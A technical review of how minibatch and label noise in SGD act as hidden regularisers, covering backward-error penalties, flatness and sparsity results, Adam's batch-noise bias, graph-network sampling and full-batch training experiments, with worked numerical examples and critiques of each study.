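The derivation drops terms of order (mη)³, where m is the number of batches per epoch and η is the learning rate, so it is accurate only when mη is small. In practice mη is usually large. With 391 batches per epoch and a learning rate of 0.1, it is about 39. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is extreme, but point out that most earlier theories dropped even the second-order terms. Near the learning rate at which training becomes unstable, the series of corrections does not converge.

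The theory also assumes that each example appears exactly once per epoch. The batch gradients then add up to m times the full gradient, and to first order the noise cancels by the end of the epoch. When batches are drawn independently, the noise does not cancel and leaves a random scatter that is larger than the drift when steps are small. Many earlier theories assumed independent draws and so mainly described the scatter. The newer analysis better fits the usual practice of shuffling.

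If a network fits every example exactly, every batch gradient is zero and so is the penalty. In the example above, the penalty could distinguish between the two solutions only because neither was a minimum for both batches. The penalty can affect which exact fit SGD reaches by changing its path, but it can't move the weights from one exact fit to another afterwards. Noise that persists after an exact fit, such as random changes to the labels, has different effects.

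A hidden penalty does not explain everything about SGD. The paper *SGD* (2021) constructs convex problems on which SGD learns successfully but minimising the training loss plus a penalty fails, so SGD is not even approximately minimising a penalised training loss on them.

### Adding the penalty by hand

Since mη is rarely small in practice, experiments are needed to tell whether the penalty matters in real training. Smith and colleagues trained a small Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32. With the ordinary loss, test accuracy was highest at a learning rate of 1/64. They then lowered the rate to 1/512, which weakens the hidden penalty, and added the same penalty to the loss with an adjustable coefficient in place of η. The best coefficient was also 1/64, as the theory predicts, although mη at that learning rate is about 24.

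The explicit penalty also removed most of the reason for using a high learning rate. Without the penalty, the rate that gave the best test accuracy was 16 times the rate that gave the best training accuracy, but the two were equal once it was added. Smith and colleagues recorded the highest test accuracy at any point in each run and averaged the best five of seven runs, which inflates the accuracies, but they did this both with and without the penalty. A more serious limitation is that their penalty covers the full gradient as well as the disagreement between batches, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

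Another experiment compared the effects of the drift and the random scatter. It used n-step SGD, which takes n small steps on each batch before moving to the next. Sixteen steps at a learning rate of 0.001 move the weights about as far as one step at 0.016, with the same noise to first order, but the hidden penalty is 16 times weaker. If SGD generalised well because of the scatter, both versions should do equally well. After 400 epochs, ordinary SGD reached 93.5% test accuracy and 16-step SGD only 88.8%, each at its best learning rate. Too few updates can't explain the lower accuracy, because the 16-step version made 16 times as many. Larger steps could not make up for the weaker penalty, because training became unstable first.

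A year earlier, Smith and De had helped explain the benefit of small batches in terms of temperature, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which sets the strength of the scatter. The 16-step result counts against that explanation, at least for this network. But the penalty on disagreement depends on the same ratio, so experiments that vary only the learning rate and batch size cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

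### Why disagreement should predict the gap

A penalty on disagreement can reduce overfitting only if the two are related. Roberts (2021), in *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error*, a paper that dates from a 2018 workshop, calculated how much one gradient step widens the generalisation gap. The gradient over the training set is the true gradient over the whole data source plus an error, which depends on the examples that happen to be in the set. Following that error lowers the training loss but does nothing for new data. On average, a full-batch step therefore widens the gap by

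η × (variance of single-example gradients) / N

where N is the number of training examples. For a model with many weights, the variance is the sum over all of them.

Suppose a model has one weight, its per-example gradients have a mean of 4 and a variance of 6 across the data source, and the training set has three examples. The square of the training gradient then averages 4² + 6/3 = 18. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step lowers the training loss by 0.18 on average and the test loss by 0.16, so the generalisation gap widens by 0.02. With 300 examples, it would widen by 0.0002.

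SGD's hidden penalty contains the same variance. If each epoch has two batches, the penalty on disagreement between their gradients is, on average, exactly a quarter of the amount by which the next full-batch step would widen the generalisation gap. SGD thus favours weights from which further training would overfit more slowly. Roberts attributes the difference between SGD and full-batch gradient descent (GD) to repetition, because GD follows the same sampling error at every step, whereas successive SGD batches have separate errors.

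The calculation treats the training set as a fresh sample at the current weights. As a network fits its examples, its average gradient on them diverges from the average gradient on new data, which also contributes to the generalisation gap. Roberts notes this extra term but reports no experiments.

### Batches as a bootstrap sample

The bootstrap is a statistical method for estimating, from a single dataset, how much a result would change with new data. To judge the uncertainty of an average height based on 100 people, a statistician draws 100 heights at random from the list, allowing repeats, and recomputes the average many times this way. The spread of these averages approximates the spread that new groups of people would produce. Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025) interpret SGD similarly in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*. SGD's batches are random samples from the training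 set, so the differences between their gradients indicate how much the gradient would change with new data.

As in stability theory, the generalisation gap can be estimated from how far the final weights move when a new example replaces one in the training set. With a single weight, the expected gap is roughly half the curvature of the training loss times the average squared movement. A curvature of 10 and a typical movement of 0.1 give a gap of 0.05. On this account, a sharp direction adds little to the gap if the choice of examples hardly moves the weights along it. The formula applies to the solution that training reaches, whereas uniform stability has to cover the worst possible dataset.

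Lan and colleagues derive a two-part upper limit on this movement. One part depends on how much gradients vary across the data source. SGD's batches provide an estimate of that variation, and its hidden penalty reduces it. The other part depends on how untypical the examples used at each step were, and SGD doesn't control it. The derivation assumes small steps, a final training gradient close to zero, and weights that hardly change when one example does. It therefore describes what determines the gap in a stable training run, but it doesn't prove that SGD is stable.

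Their toy experiment uses 30 functions of two weights to represent all possible data. Every function has a valley at (7, 7) and a second valley or peak at one of eight other places. A training set is 30 random draws with replacement, so some functions appear several times and others never. By chance, a training set can contain too many functions with a valley in the same wrong place. The average over the training set then has a false minimum there, where the training loss is low and the test loss is high.

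Lan and colleagues ran GD, SGD, and GD with added Gaussian noise for 200 steps from 100 starting points. SGD's average test loss was 5.33, compared with about 11 and 14 for the other two methods. In one training set, the false minimum was deeper and wider than the one at (7, 7), but SGD still settled at (7, 7), where the functions disagreed less. A preference for flat minima would have led it to the false minimum. The Gaussian noise did not depend on the data, so it couldn't steer GD away from regions where the functions disagreed.

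The design favours SGD because all the functions share the good minimum, so agreement between them identifies it. SGD still did badly from some starting points. In one such case, adding an explicit penalty for the part of the limit that SGD does not control led to a good solution.

Adding that second penalty to SGD also helped in larger tests. In a regression problem with 40 examples and 100 inputs, the best test loss with both penalties was 14% lower than with only the first. A simplified version of the second penalty reduced the test loss of a small network trained on pictures of clothing, though training took 2.2 times as long. These results suggest that SGD can benefit from more regularisation of this kind, but they don't show how much of SGD's advantage over GD comes from its hidden penalty.

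### Batch noise under Adam

Many large models, including most language models, are trained with Adam, whose hidden terms differ from those of SGD. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, determine how far back these averages reach, which is roughly 10 steps for a value of 0.9 and 1,000 steps for 0.999. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extended backward error analysis to Adam, and *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) worked out how batch noise changes the hidden terms.

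For SGD with momentum, they find that the use of past gradients adds to both penalties, the one on the full gradient and the one on disagreement between batches. Adam behaves differently. If β₂ is larger than β₁, as it usually is, and there is no batch noise, Adam's running averages push training towards weights with larger gradients, which works against regularisation. The strength of this push is

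β₂/(1 − β₂) − β₁/(1 − β₁)

This is 990 for the default values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, 10 if β₂ is 0.95 instead, and zero if β₁ and β₂ are equal. Batch noise adds an opposing term that grows as the batches get smaller.

The best β₂ should therefore depend on the batch size. With β₁ fixed at 0.9, a higher β₂ should favour flatter solutions when the batch size is well below a turning point, and a β₂ close to β₁ should favour them when it is well above. The turning point is about twice the simple noise scale, which is the variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the full gradient. If the noise scale is 1,000, the turning point is a batch of about 2,000 examples.

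Cattaneo and Shigida found this reversal in a small transformer they trained on WikiText-2 until it overfitted. A higher β₂ mostly improved the best validation perplexity with small batches but worsened it with large ones. They saw a similar reversal in sharpness when they trained a 280-million-parameter language model on about 25 billion tokens without repeating any data.

The theory leaves out several terms and predicts only the direction of the effect. It also uses sharpness as a stand-in for generalisation, which is unreliable across models. Still, it implies that when researchers compare batch sizes with β₂ fixed at 0.999, the large-batch runs may do worse because of Adam's own bias, which a different β₂ could remove without added noise.

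### Random nodes in graph networks

Wang, Vaysse and colleagues (2026) tested the theory in *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks*, using a control that keeps the sampling but removes the effect of separate batches. A graph network classifies each node using its own features and those of its neighbours. The main test used OGBN-Products, a graph of 2.45 million Amazon products with links between those that customers often buy together. The deterministic counterpart trains on the whole graph and makes one update per epoch.

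Random node sampling shuffles the nodes at the start of each epoch and divides them into equal batches, here ten. Training on a batch uses only the links between nodes in that batch, so each epoch leaves out about 90% of the links, a different 90% each time. Testing uses the whole graph. Random node sampling therefore both removes links, which resembles dropout, and makes a separate update for each batch.

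The control draws the same kind of groups and loses the same share of links, but it adds up the gradients from all ten groups and makes a single update. This keeps the effect of missing links and eliminates the penalty on disagreement between batches. The figures are test accuracies averaged over five seeds, with uncertainties of at most 0.4 points:

| Training | SGD | SGD with momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
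| Whole graph | 72.04% | 78.89% | 80.08% |
| Random groups, merged into one update | 70.94% | 76.84% | 83.01% |
| Random groups, one update each | 77.70% | 82.60% | 83.15% |

With plain SGD, removing links lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, and making separate updates then raised it by 6.8. The pattern with momentum was similar. With Adam, removing links raised accuracy by 2.9 points, and separate updates added only 0.1, which is within the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues conclude that both effects are necessary for the strong performance of random node sampling. Their Adam results don't support this, since separate updates made practically no difference there. In addition, their derivation of the penalty covers SGD but not Adam.

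Random node sampling matched or beat whole-graph training on eight of ten datasets. Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate, dropout and weight decay separately for each method. The largest gain was on a dataset from a Slovak social network, where accuracy rose from 38.20% to 47.79% when half of the nodes had training labels. Sampling did worse on a small, very dense graph and on a fraud-detection task in which fewer than 1% of the labels were positive.

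Removing links does not always help. Using more groups removes more links, and on two of the three graphs in the main benchmark the best number of groups was only two. On one of these graphs, accuracy fell from 77.23% to 75.38% for SGFormer, a network in which every node can draw on every other node, probably because each batch leaves out most of the nodes it would otherwise use.

Wang and colleagues also compared random node sampling with methods that choose groups of connected nodes. On all three graphs in the main benchmark, random node sampling had by far the lowest gradient variance, measured before training, and the best test accuracy. They argue that low variance makes training more stable. But lower variance also means a smaller penalty on disagreement, so this comparison doesn't support the idea that the penalty causes the benefit.

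The large gain from separate updates under SGD may simply come from making more updates. All the runs in the table lasted 1,000 epochs, so the runs with one update per group made 10,000 updates and the others made 1,000, at the same learning rate. Wang and colleagues report no training accuracy, so the whole-graph run with plain SGD may not have finished fitting its data. The momentum results are consistent with this. Momentum of 0.9 makes steps about ten times as large when the gradient is steady, and with it whole-graph training reached 78.89%, slightly more than plain SGD reached with ten times as many updates. Running the merged control for 10,000 epochs, with its own learning rate, would show how much of the gain comes from regularisation and how much from faster training.

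## Noise that keeps acting after the training data are fitted, 2018 to 2026

Ordinary batch noise and the hidden penalty both vanish once a network fits every example exactly, so training stops where it first reaches zero loss. The stopping point matters because exact fits are rarely isolated. If a network with one output and a million weights must fit 50,000 targets, each target normally removes one degree of freedom, leaving a 950,000-dimensional set of exact fits. Noise that persists after the fit can move the weights along this set. The simplest such noise is label noise, a new random error that the training program adds to an example's label each time it uses the example.

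### Two weights and one noisy label

Suppose a model's output is ab, the product of two weights, and the target is 1. The loss is half the square of the residual r, which is the output minus the target. The loss has a slope of rb with respect to a and ra with respect to b, so one step at a learning rate η gives

a → a − ηrb and b → b − ηra

When we square the new weights and subtract, the terms in ηrab cancel, leaving

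a² − b² → (a² − b²)(1 − η²r²)

Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* that this identity holds exactly at every step, whatever the residual r. The imbalance a² − b² changes only while r is nonzero. Without label noise, r soon reaches zero and the imbalance stops changing. For example, if training starts at a = 2 and b = 0.5, the output is already 1, so r is zero and the weights never move.

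If the program now adds 1 to the target or subtracts 1 from it at random, the residual at the same starting point is −1 or +1, so r² is 1 either way. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the imbalance by about 0.99, and it falls from 4 − 0.25 = 3.75 to 0.1 in a little over 300 steps. It shrinks slightly faster than 1% a step because the output also fluctuates around 1, which adds to the residual. For label errors of size σ, *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) gives the average rate near a = b as η²σ²/(1 − η) in this notation, which is 1.1% here.

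The drift leads to the flattest solution. At an exact fit, the only non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian is a² + b², which is 4.25 at the start and 2 at a = b = 1. The noise averages zero, but it moves the weights steadily in one direction. It also keeps the output from settling, with typical deviations of about a third at this learning rate. If the label noise then stops, the output returns to 1 and the imbalance hardly changes.

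Generalisation does not improve here, because every exact fit has the same output. Moving along the set of exact fits can affect the test loss only if the fits make different predictions on new data.

### Label noise as a penalty on sharpness

*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that this drift occurs in smooth networks of any width and depth trained on squared error. With a small learning rate, SGD with label noise moves away from an exact fit unless that fit is a local minimum, among exact fits, of the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights, averaged over the training examples. At an exact fit, this average equals the trace of the Hessian.

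One can picture the exact fits as the floor of a valley. Label errors shake the weights from side to side across the valley but not along it. In steep directions the errors cause larger kicks, but the slope also pulls the weights back harder. The two effects cancel, so for a batch size B the fluctuations have a variance of about ησ²/(2B) in every direction across the valley. In a direction with curvature h, a fluctuation of variance s raises the average loss by ½hs. Adding up the directions gives an average extra loss of

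(ησ²/4B) × (trace of the Hessian)

During training, the weights drift to where the valley is wider, which lowers this extra loss. In the two-weight model with η = 0.1, the extra loss falls from about 0.11 at the start to 0.05 at a = b = 1.

Blanc and colleagues proved only that the weights start to drift, over a distance too small to affect predictions. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved that training continues until it is near a point where the gradient of the training loss plus the penalty is close to zero. Their result also covers larger learning rates, for which the penalty on an eigenvalue h changes from h/4 to −ln(1 − ηh/2)/(2η). With η = 0.1, the penalty on an eigenvalue of 2 rises only from 0.50 to 0.53, but the penalty on an eigenvalue of 19, close to the limit of 20 at which GD becomes unstable, rises from 4.75 to about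 15. High learning rates therefore penalise mainly the sharpest directions. Momentum of 0.9 makes the whole penalty ten times as strong.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, described the entire drift in the limit of very small learning rates η. The weights settle into their side-to-side fluctuations after about 1/η steps, but take about 1/η² steps to move a substantial distance along the valley. For η = 0.01, these are 100 and 10,000 steps. Test performance can therefore keep improving long after the training loss has levelled off.

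Blanc and colleagues observed this delay when they trained a model to recover a 100 × 100 matrix from 2,500 measurements. The matrix had rank 5, meaning that all its rows are weighted sums of the same five rows. Training error fell quickly to zero with and without label noise. Test error levelled off at a high value without the noise, but with it also fell to zero, much later than training error. They also fitted small networks to 12 points on a plane. The fitted curve depended on the initial weights when there was no label noise, but with label noise, ten different starts led to similar curves that switched between bending upwards and downwards about as few times as the data allowed.

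Damian and colleagues tested the effect on CIFAR-10 with a residual network, without data augmentation or weight decay. They began with two networks that classified every training image correctly but generalised badly. One had been trained with full-batch GD and had a test accuracy of 76%. The other had been trained to fit random labels and then the true ones, and had a test accuracy of 48%. They continued training both in batches of 256, replacing each label at random with a probability of 0.2. The first network reached the test accuracy that ordinary SGD achieves from a random start, and the second came within one percentage point of it. The trace of the Hessian fell as accuracy rose.

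This experiment does not isolate the effect of noise in the updates, because random label changes in classification also alter the loss that training minimises. The best prediction is then no longer completely certain. With squared error, by contrast, symmetric label errors add only a constant to the expected loss. A closer deterministic counterpart to the experiment would train on fixed, smoothed labels that give the same expected loss.

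### From flat solutions to sparse ones

The link from flatness to generalisation is easiest to follow in a diagonal linear network, which is a linear regression in which each coefficient is the product of two weights, cⱼ = aⱼbⱼ. It can represent only linear functions, but it trains differently from ordinary regression. If every feature has a mean square of 1, the trace of the Hessian at an exact fit is the sum of all the aⱼ² + bⱼ². For a given coefficient, aⱼ² + bⱼ² has a minimum of 2|cⱼ|, reached when the two weights are equal in size. The flattest exact fit is therefore the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Statisticians use the same criterion in the lasso, a method for finding sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are zero.

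Here is an invented dataset with more features than examples:

| Example | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) fit these labels exactly, and so do (0, 1, 1, 1) and every weighted average of the two. The first solution has the smallest sum of absolute values, 1, and label noise leads to it. GD from very large initial weights approaches the solution with the smallest sum of squares, (¾, ¼, ¼, ¼). Suppose the label really is feature 1, and new inputs have independent random signs. The sparse solution then makes no errors, while the GD solution has an average squared error of 4 × (¼)² = 0.25.

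Li and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If only κ of d coefficients are non-zero, SGD with label noise finds them from almost any start with a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, whereas GD from very large initial weights needs a number proportional to d. With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, κ ln d is about 92, though the theorem does not specify the constants of proportionality. Large initial weights put GD in the kernel, or lazy, regime, where the weights change very little relative to their size. Label noise moves training out of this regime. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) attributes this effect in two-layer linear networks to oscillations of the second layer.

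Gradient descent without label noise can also find sparse solutions if it starts from small weights, so the noise is not necessary for finding them. The theorem shows that label noise removes this dependence on the starting point.

### Why Gaussian noise does not do the same

Not every kind of noise has this effect. In *Shape Matters*, HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) compared label noise with Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction, using a similar model in which each coefficient is the square of one weight. A label error moves each weight in proportion to its size, so small weights receive little noise, whereas Gaussian noise moves all weights by similar amounts.

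A random walk shows how noise that scales with a weight differs from noise of a fixed size. Suppose a weight starts at 1 and each step randomly raises or lowers it by half its current value. One step up and one down multiply it by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and ten of each leave it at about 0.06. Nearly all runs end close to zero, but the average over many runs remains 1 because a few grow very large. If each step is always 0.5 instead, a step up and a step down cancel, so the runs spread out without being drawn towards zero.

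HaoChen and colleagues proved that label noise recovers a sparse target from arbitrarily large initial weights, given enough noise and a learning rate that falls in three stages. Weights not needed to represent the target shrink towards zero, while the gradient keeps the others in place. With Gaussian noise instead, the weights may never settle into a stable distribution, even if all the correct coefficients are zero. The correct solution is the flattest, but so many bad exact fits have only slightly more curvature that the random walk mostly moves among them.

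They also trained the image network VGG19 on CIFAR-100 with large batches. Gaussian noise, tuned to its best strength, reduced the validation error by about 2%. Label noise reduced it by about 15%, enough to match training with small batches.

Even label noise does not always lead to the flattest solution. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) argues that, among solutions that fit the training data exactly, SGD favours the one where gradients fluctuate least. This is also the flattest solution if all the label errors are equally large, but it may not be if a model has several outputs and some labels are noisier than others.

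Suppose a model has two outputs, ab₁ and ab₂, with targets of 1 and 4. At an exact fit, b₁ = 1/a and b₂ = 4/a, and the trace of the Hessian is 2a² + 17/a². Equal noise on both labels leads to a ≈ 1.71, where the trace is at its minimum of 11.7. If only the first label is noisy, the fluctuations are proportional to a² + 1/a² and are smallest at a = 1, where the trace is 19. Noise on one label would therefore move the model from the flattest solution to a sharper one. In experiments on four models, *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* found that solutions became sharper as the label noise became more uneven.

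### Batch noise in diagonal linear networks

Ordinary batch noise fades as the model fits its data, but its earlier effects can last. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) analyses these effects for training without label errors. Suppose each pair of weights starts at (A, 0), so that all the coefficients are zero and every imbalance is A². GD with very small steps preserves these imbalances, so A determines which exact fit it reaches. A small A leads to sparse solutions, and a large A leads to solutions whose coefficients have a small sum of squares.

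SGD reduces the imbalance at every step, in proportion to the squared residual of the example it draws. It therefore ends roughly where GD would have ended from a smaller starting size. Pesme and colleagues showed that the reduction factor for each feature is

exp(−2η × (mean square of the feature) × (total loss accumulated over training))

where the loss is a quarter of the mean squared residual. With a learning rate of 0.1, a mean square of 1 and an accumulated loss of 5, the starting size shrinks to 37% of its real value. The more slowly the loss falls, the sparser the solution becomes.

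They tested this on 40 examples with 100 features, of which five mattered. SGD reached a lower validation loss than GD from the same start. They then calculated the reduced starting size from the SGD run and started GD there. GD ended at roughly the same solution as SGD, which is good evidence for the mechanism in this model.

The proof treats SGD as a continuous random process with a limited learning rate. Pesme and colleagues also observed that the accumulated loss goes to zero for very large initial weights, which would make SGD and GD end at the same solution. Label noise still has an effect in that case. Adding it to their model increased sparsity, but too much can slow training or prevent it from converging.

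*High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of tiny steps and lets the number of weights grow instead. The random path of SGD then stays close to a predictable curve, which the paper uses to calculate the loss and the curvature at each moment. At high learning rates, the loss can rise sharply while the curvature drops. The paper's SGD draws a new example for every step, so there is no training set to overfit, and the results do not directly measure the generalisation gap. The paper also cites theory showing that large steps help SGD but harm GD in sparse regression. Pesme and colleagues may therefore have put GD at a disadvantage by giving both methods the same learning rate, the largest that converged.

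Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found a much smaller role for noise. They studied networks that multiply several full matrices and start from small weights. These networks learn the components of the target one at a time, strongest first, and the loss plateaus between components. SGD noise slowed learning but did not change the order in which the components were learned. Without label noise, SGD ended at the same values as gradient flow.

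These results are compatible with those of Pesme and colleagues. Corlouer and colleagues assume that the layers are balanced from the start, so SGD has no imbalance to reduce. They also use new data at every step, so SGD does not select among exact fits of a small training set.

### Minima too sharp for SGD to stay at

Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, gave another reason for SGD to end in flat minima. SGD cannot stay near a minimum that is too sharp for the learning rate and batch size. This explanation requires neither label errors nor a slow drift.

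Suppose a weight is close to zero, where the model fits every example exactly. The loss has a curvature of 20 for half of the examples and is flat for the other half, so the average curvature is 10. With a learning rate of 0.15, a GD step multiplies the weight by 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.5, so the weight shrinks towards the minimum. SGD with one example per step multiplies it by −2 or 1 at random. The average squared distance from the minimum therefore grows by a factor of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 per step, and the weight escapes. If each step uses a batch of B independently drawn examples, the factor is 0.25 + 2.25/B, so SGD can stay near this minimum only if B is at least 3.

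Wu and colleagues proved a general condition for models trained on squared error. If SGD is stable at an exact fit, then

√(sum of the squared Hessian eigenvalues) ≤ (1/η)√(B/μ)

The number μ measures how strongly gradient noise concentrates in steep directions, relative to the loss. In small convolutional networks, it stayed near 1 while the model grew more than a hundredfold. For GD, stability requires only that no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, GD could stay at a minimum with a hundred eigenvalues of 19. SGD with a batch size of 4 and μ = 1 could not, because the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues is 190 there, and SGD is stable only if it is at most 20.

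The escape is fast because the noise grows with the loss. A small disturbance raises the loss, which strengthens the noise and causes a larger disturbance. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to a sharp minimum with GD, then switched to SGD at the same learning rate. The networks reached a region of high loss in about ten steps. In VGG and residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, the measured sharpness stayed below the predicted limit and sometimes came close to it.

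This qualifies a statement by Damian and colleagues that ordinary SGD would remain at their badly generalising starting points because both the gradient and the noise vanish there. That is true exactly at a minimum, but a real network is only near one, and if the minimum is unstable, any small deviation grows. Once SGD reaches a minimum flat enough to be stable, ordinary batch noise has no further effect, while label noise keeps moving the weights towards even flatter solutions.

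### When flat or sparse solutions generalise badly

None of these results alone shows that noise reduces overfitting. Wu and colleagues leave the connection between their measure of sharpness and generalisation as an open question. The three-example dataset shows how the connection can fail. Suppose the label is really feature 2 plus feature 3 plus feature 4, so the correct coefficients are (0, 1, 1, 1). The training data are exactly the same as before, and label noise again leads to (1, 0, 0, 0). These are the average squared errors on new inputs:

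| Coefficients | Trace of the Hessian | Test error if only feature 1 matters | Test error if features 2 to 4 matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0), the flattest fit | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (¾, ¼, ¼, ¼), the smallest sum of squares | 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The trace is calculated for weights of equal size within each pair. If features 2 to 4 matter, the flattest fit has a higher test error than always predicting zero, which has an error of 3. Every fit in the table has zero training loss, so the generalisation gap equals the test error. Label noise would close the gap in one case and widen it from 2.25 to 4 in the other, and it is impossible to tell from the training data which case applies.

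A preference for sparse solutions is wrong when many features each contribute a little, and the sample-size guarantee of Li and colleagues is then no longer useful. If 50 of 100 features matter, κ ln d is about 230, but 100 independent examples without label errors already determine all the coefficients. Whether a target is sparse also depends on how one describes the inputs, since replacing the features with mixtures of them can turn a target with one non-zero coefficient into one with many.

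Wen and colleagues found the same problem in nonlinear networks, where algorithms that minimise sharpness sometimes find solutions that generalise badly. In other cases these algorithms succeed even though some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, so flatness alone cannot explain their success.

Classification adds a difficulty besides the rescaling objection. Making a linear classifier's outputs larger also makes it flatter, and can lower the loss, without changing any predicted class. The curvature of the loss on an example is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of the correct class. If doubling the weights raises q from 0.9 to 0.988, the curvature on that example falls by a factor of more than seven.

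Flatness does guarantee good generalisation in some settings. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) lists several such proofs, including some that allow for noisy labels. The proofs are complete for the sparse regression problems above, because the flattest solution is also the correct one. For image-recognition networks, the evidence is the association between flatness and test accuracy in particular experiments, such as those of Damian and colleagues.

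The way a model combines its weights also affects which solutions noise favours. Aladrah and colleagues used this to design a model whose coefficients drift towards −1 or +1 instead of zero. Each coefficient is ½b(3a² − b² + 3) instead of the product ab. On a physics problem in which the correct interactions between particles are all −1 or +1, the model performed as well as one with a tuned explicit penalty. The benefit depended on knowing in advance what kind of solution was correct.

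## Training with no randomness at all, 2021 to 2026

By 2020, experiments had shown that training with very large batches could lower test accuracy even when it fitted the training data better. A possible theoretical explanation was that SGD carries a hidden penalty on disagreement between batches. If full-batch GD lacks that penalty, adding it to the loss should make up for the missing noise. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this by training ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every update.

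### From 75% to 96% accuracy

The SGD baseline used batches of 128 images, momentum, weight decay, and random flips and crops. Geiping and colleagues first kept these settings and simply averaged the gradient over the whole training set before each update. Batch normalisation would have added noise of its own, so they computed its statistics over blocks of 128 images whose membership never changed. They then adjusted full-batch training in stages. The figures are averages over five runs:

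| Training | Updates | Final training loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 117,000 | 0.0017 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 0.521 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 0.0353 | 87.36% |
| With gradient clipping too | 3,000 | 0.0017 | 93.85% |
| With gradient penalty and higher learning rate too | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.54% |
| Same, with the penalty over smaller blocks | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.68% |

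Full-batch GD makes only 300 updates in 300 epochs, after which its training loss was still about 300 times as high as SGD's. Geiping and colleagues therefore extended training to 3,000 updates. They raised the learning rate gradually to 0.4 over the first 400 updates, then lowered it to about 0.1. The peak rate was four times SGD's, but far below the 39 that the linear scaling rule suggests. Accuracy rose by 12 points, though the training loss remained about 20 times as high as SGD's. The main obstacle was now instability, with the loss suddenly jumping and then recovering. Lower learning rates reduced the jumps but slowed training. They also weaken the hidden penalty that GD has even without batches.

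Gradient clipping made training more stable by limiting the gradient's length to 0.25. It shortens a gradient of length 1 to 0.25 without changing its direction, so at a learning rate of 0.4, ignoring momentum, the step shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1. Gradients shorter than 0.25 stay as they are, so clipping works like a lower learning rate that applies only where the loss is steep. Clipping brought the training loss down to SGD's level and raised accuracy by another 6.5 points.

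The last change was to add SGD's hidden penalty to the loss at the strength given by the theory, using the fixed blocks of images in place of random batches. The exact gradient of this penalty involves second derivatives, which are slow to compute, so Geiping and colleagues estimated it from two ordinary gradients for each block, one at the current weights and one after moving the weights a tiny distance along the first gradient.

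For example, the loss w⁴/4 has a gradient of w³, which is 1 at w = 1. Half the squared gradient is w⁶/2, whose slope at that point is 3. If the program moves w to 1.01, the gradient rises by 0.0303 to 1.0303, and dividing that rise by 0.01 gives an estimate of 3.03 for the slope.

At a learning rate of 0.4, the penalty raised accuracy to 94.70% with blocks of 128 images and 94.97% with blocks of 32. Smaller blocks bring the penalty closer to one applied to each image's gradient. Doubling the learning rate to 0.8, which also doubles the penalty, gave the final accuracies of 95.54% and 95.68%, respectively. Without the penalty, the same doubling reduced accuracy from 93.85% to 93.75%.

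### Optimisation and regularisation

Most of the initial shortfall of 20.3 points came from poor optimisation. Longer training and clipping recovered 18.4 points, and with them full-batch GD fitted the training images as well as SGD did. Its validation error was still 6.15%, compared with 4.30% for SGD. Since the training losses were equal, the remaining gap of about 1.9 points was a difference in generalisation, and the penalty and higher learning rate removed it.

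This division is only approximate, because the changes depend on each other. Clipping may also regularise, since the loss around the final weights was flatter when clipping was used. A single run with the penalty but no clipping reached only 91.08%. Another run without clipping made 40,000 updates at a tenth of the learning rate and reached 92.19%, so taking many small steps was not an adequate substitute for clipping.

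Label smoothing had helped restore accuracy with very large batches on ImageNet, but when Geiping and colleagues added it to the longer training, average accuracy was 85.94%, compared with 87.36% without it. One run at 70% lowered the label-smoothing average, but even without that run it was 90.34%, well below the result with clipping.

### Controls for the penalty and the noise

Adding the penalty to SGD changed the accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which is within the variation between runs. A regulariser that was useful in general should have helped SGD more, so this result fits the theory that SGD already has the penalty implicitly. The full set of changes harmed SGD. A single run with clipping and the penalty reached 93.23%, and a single run with the penalty over smaller blocks reached 84.35%.

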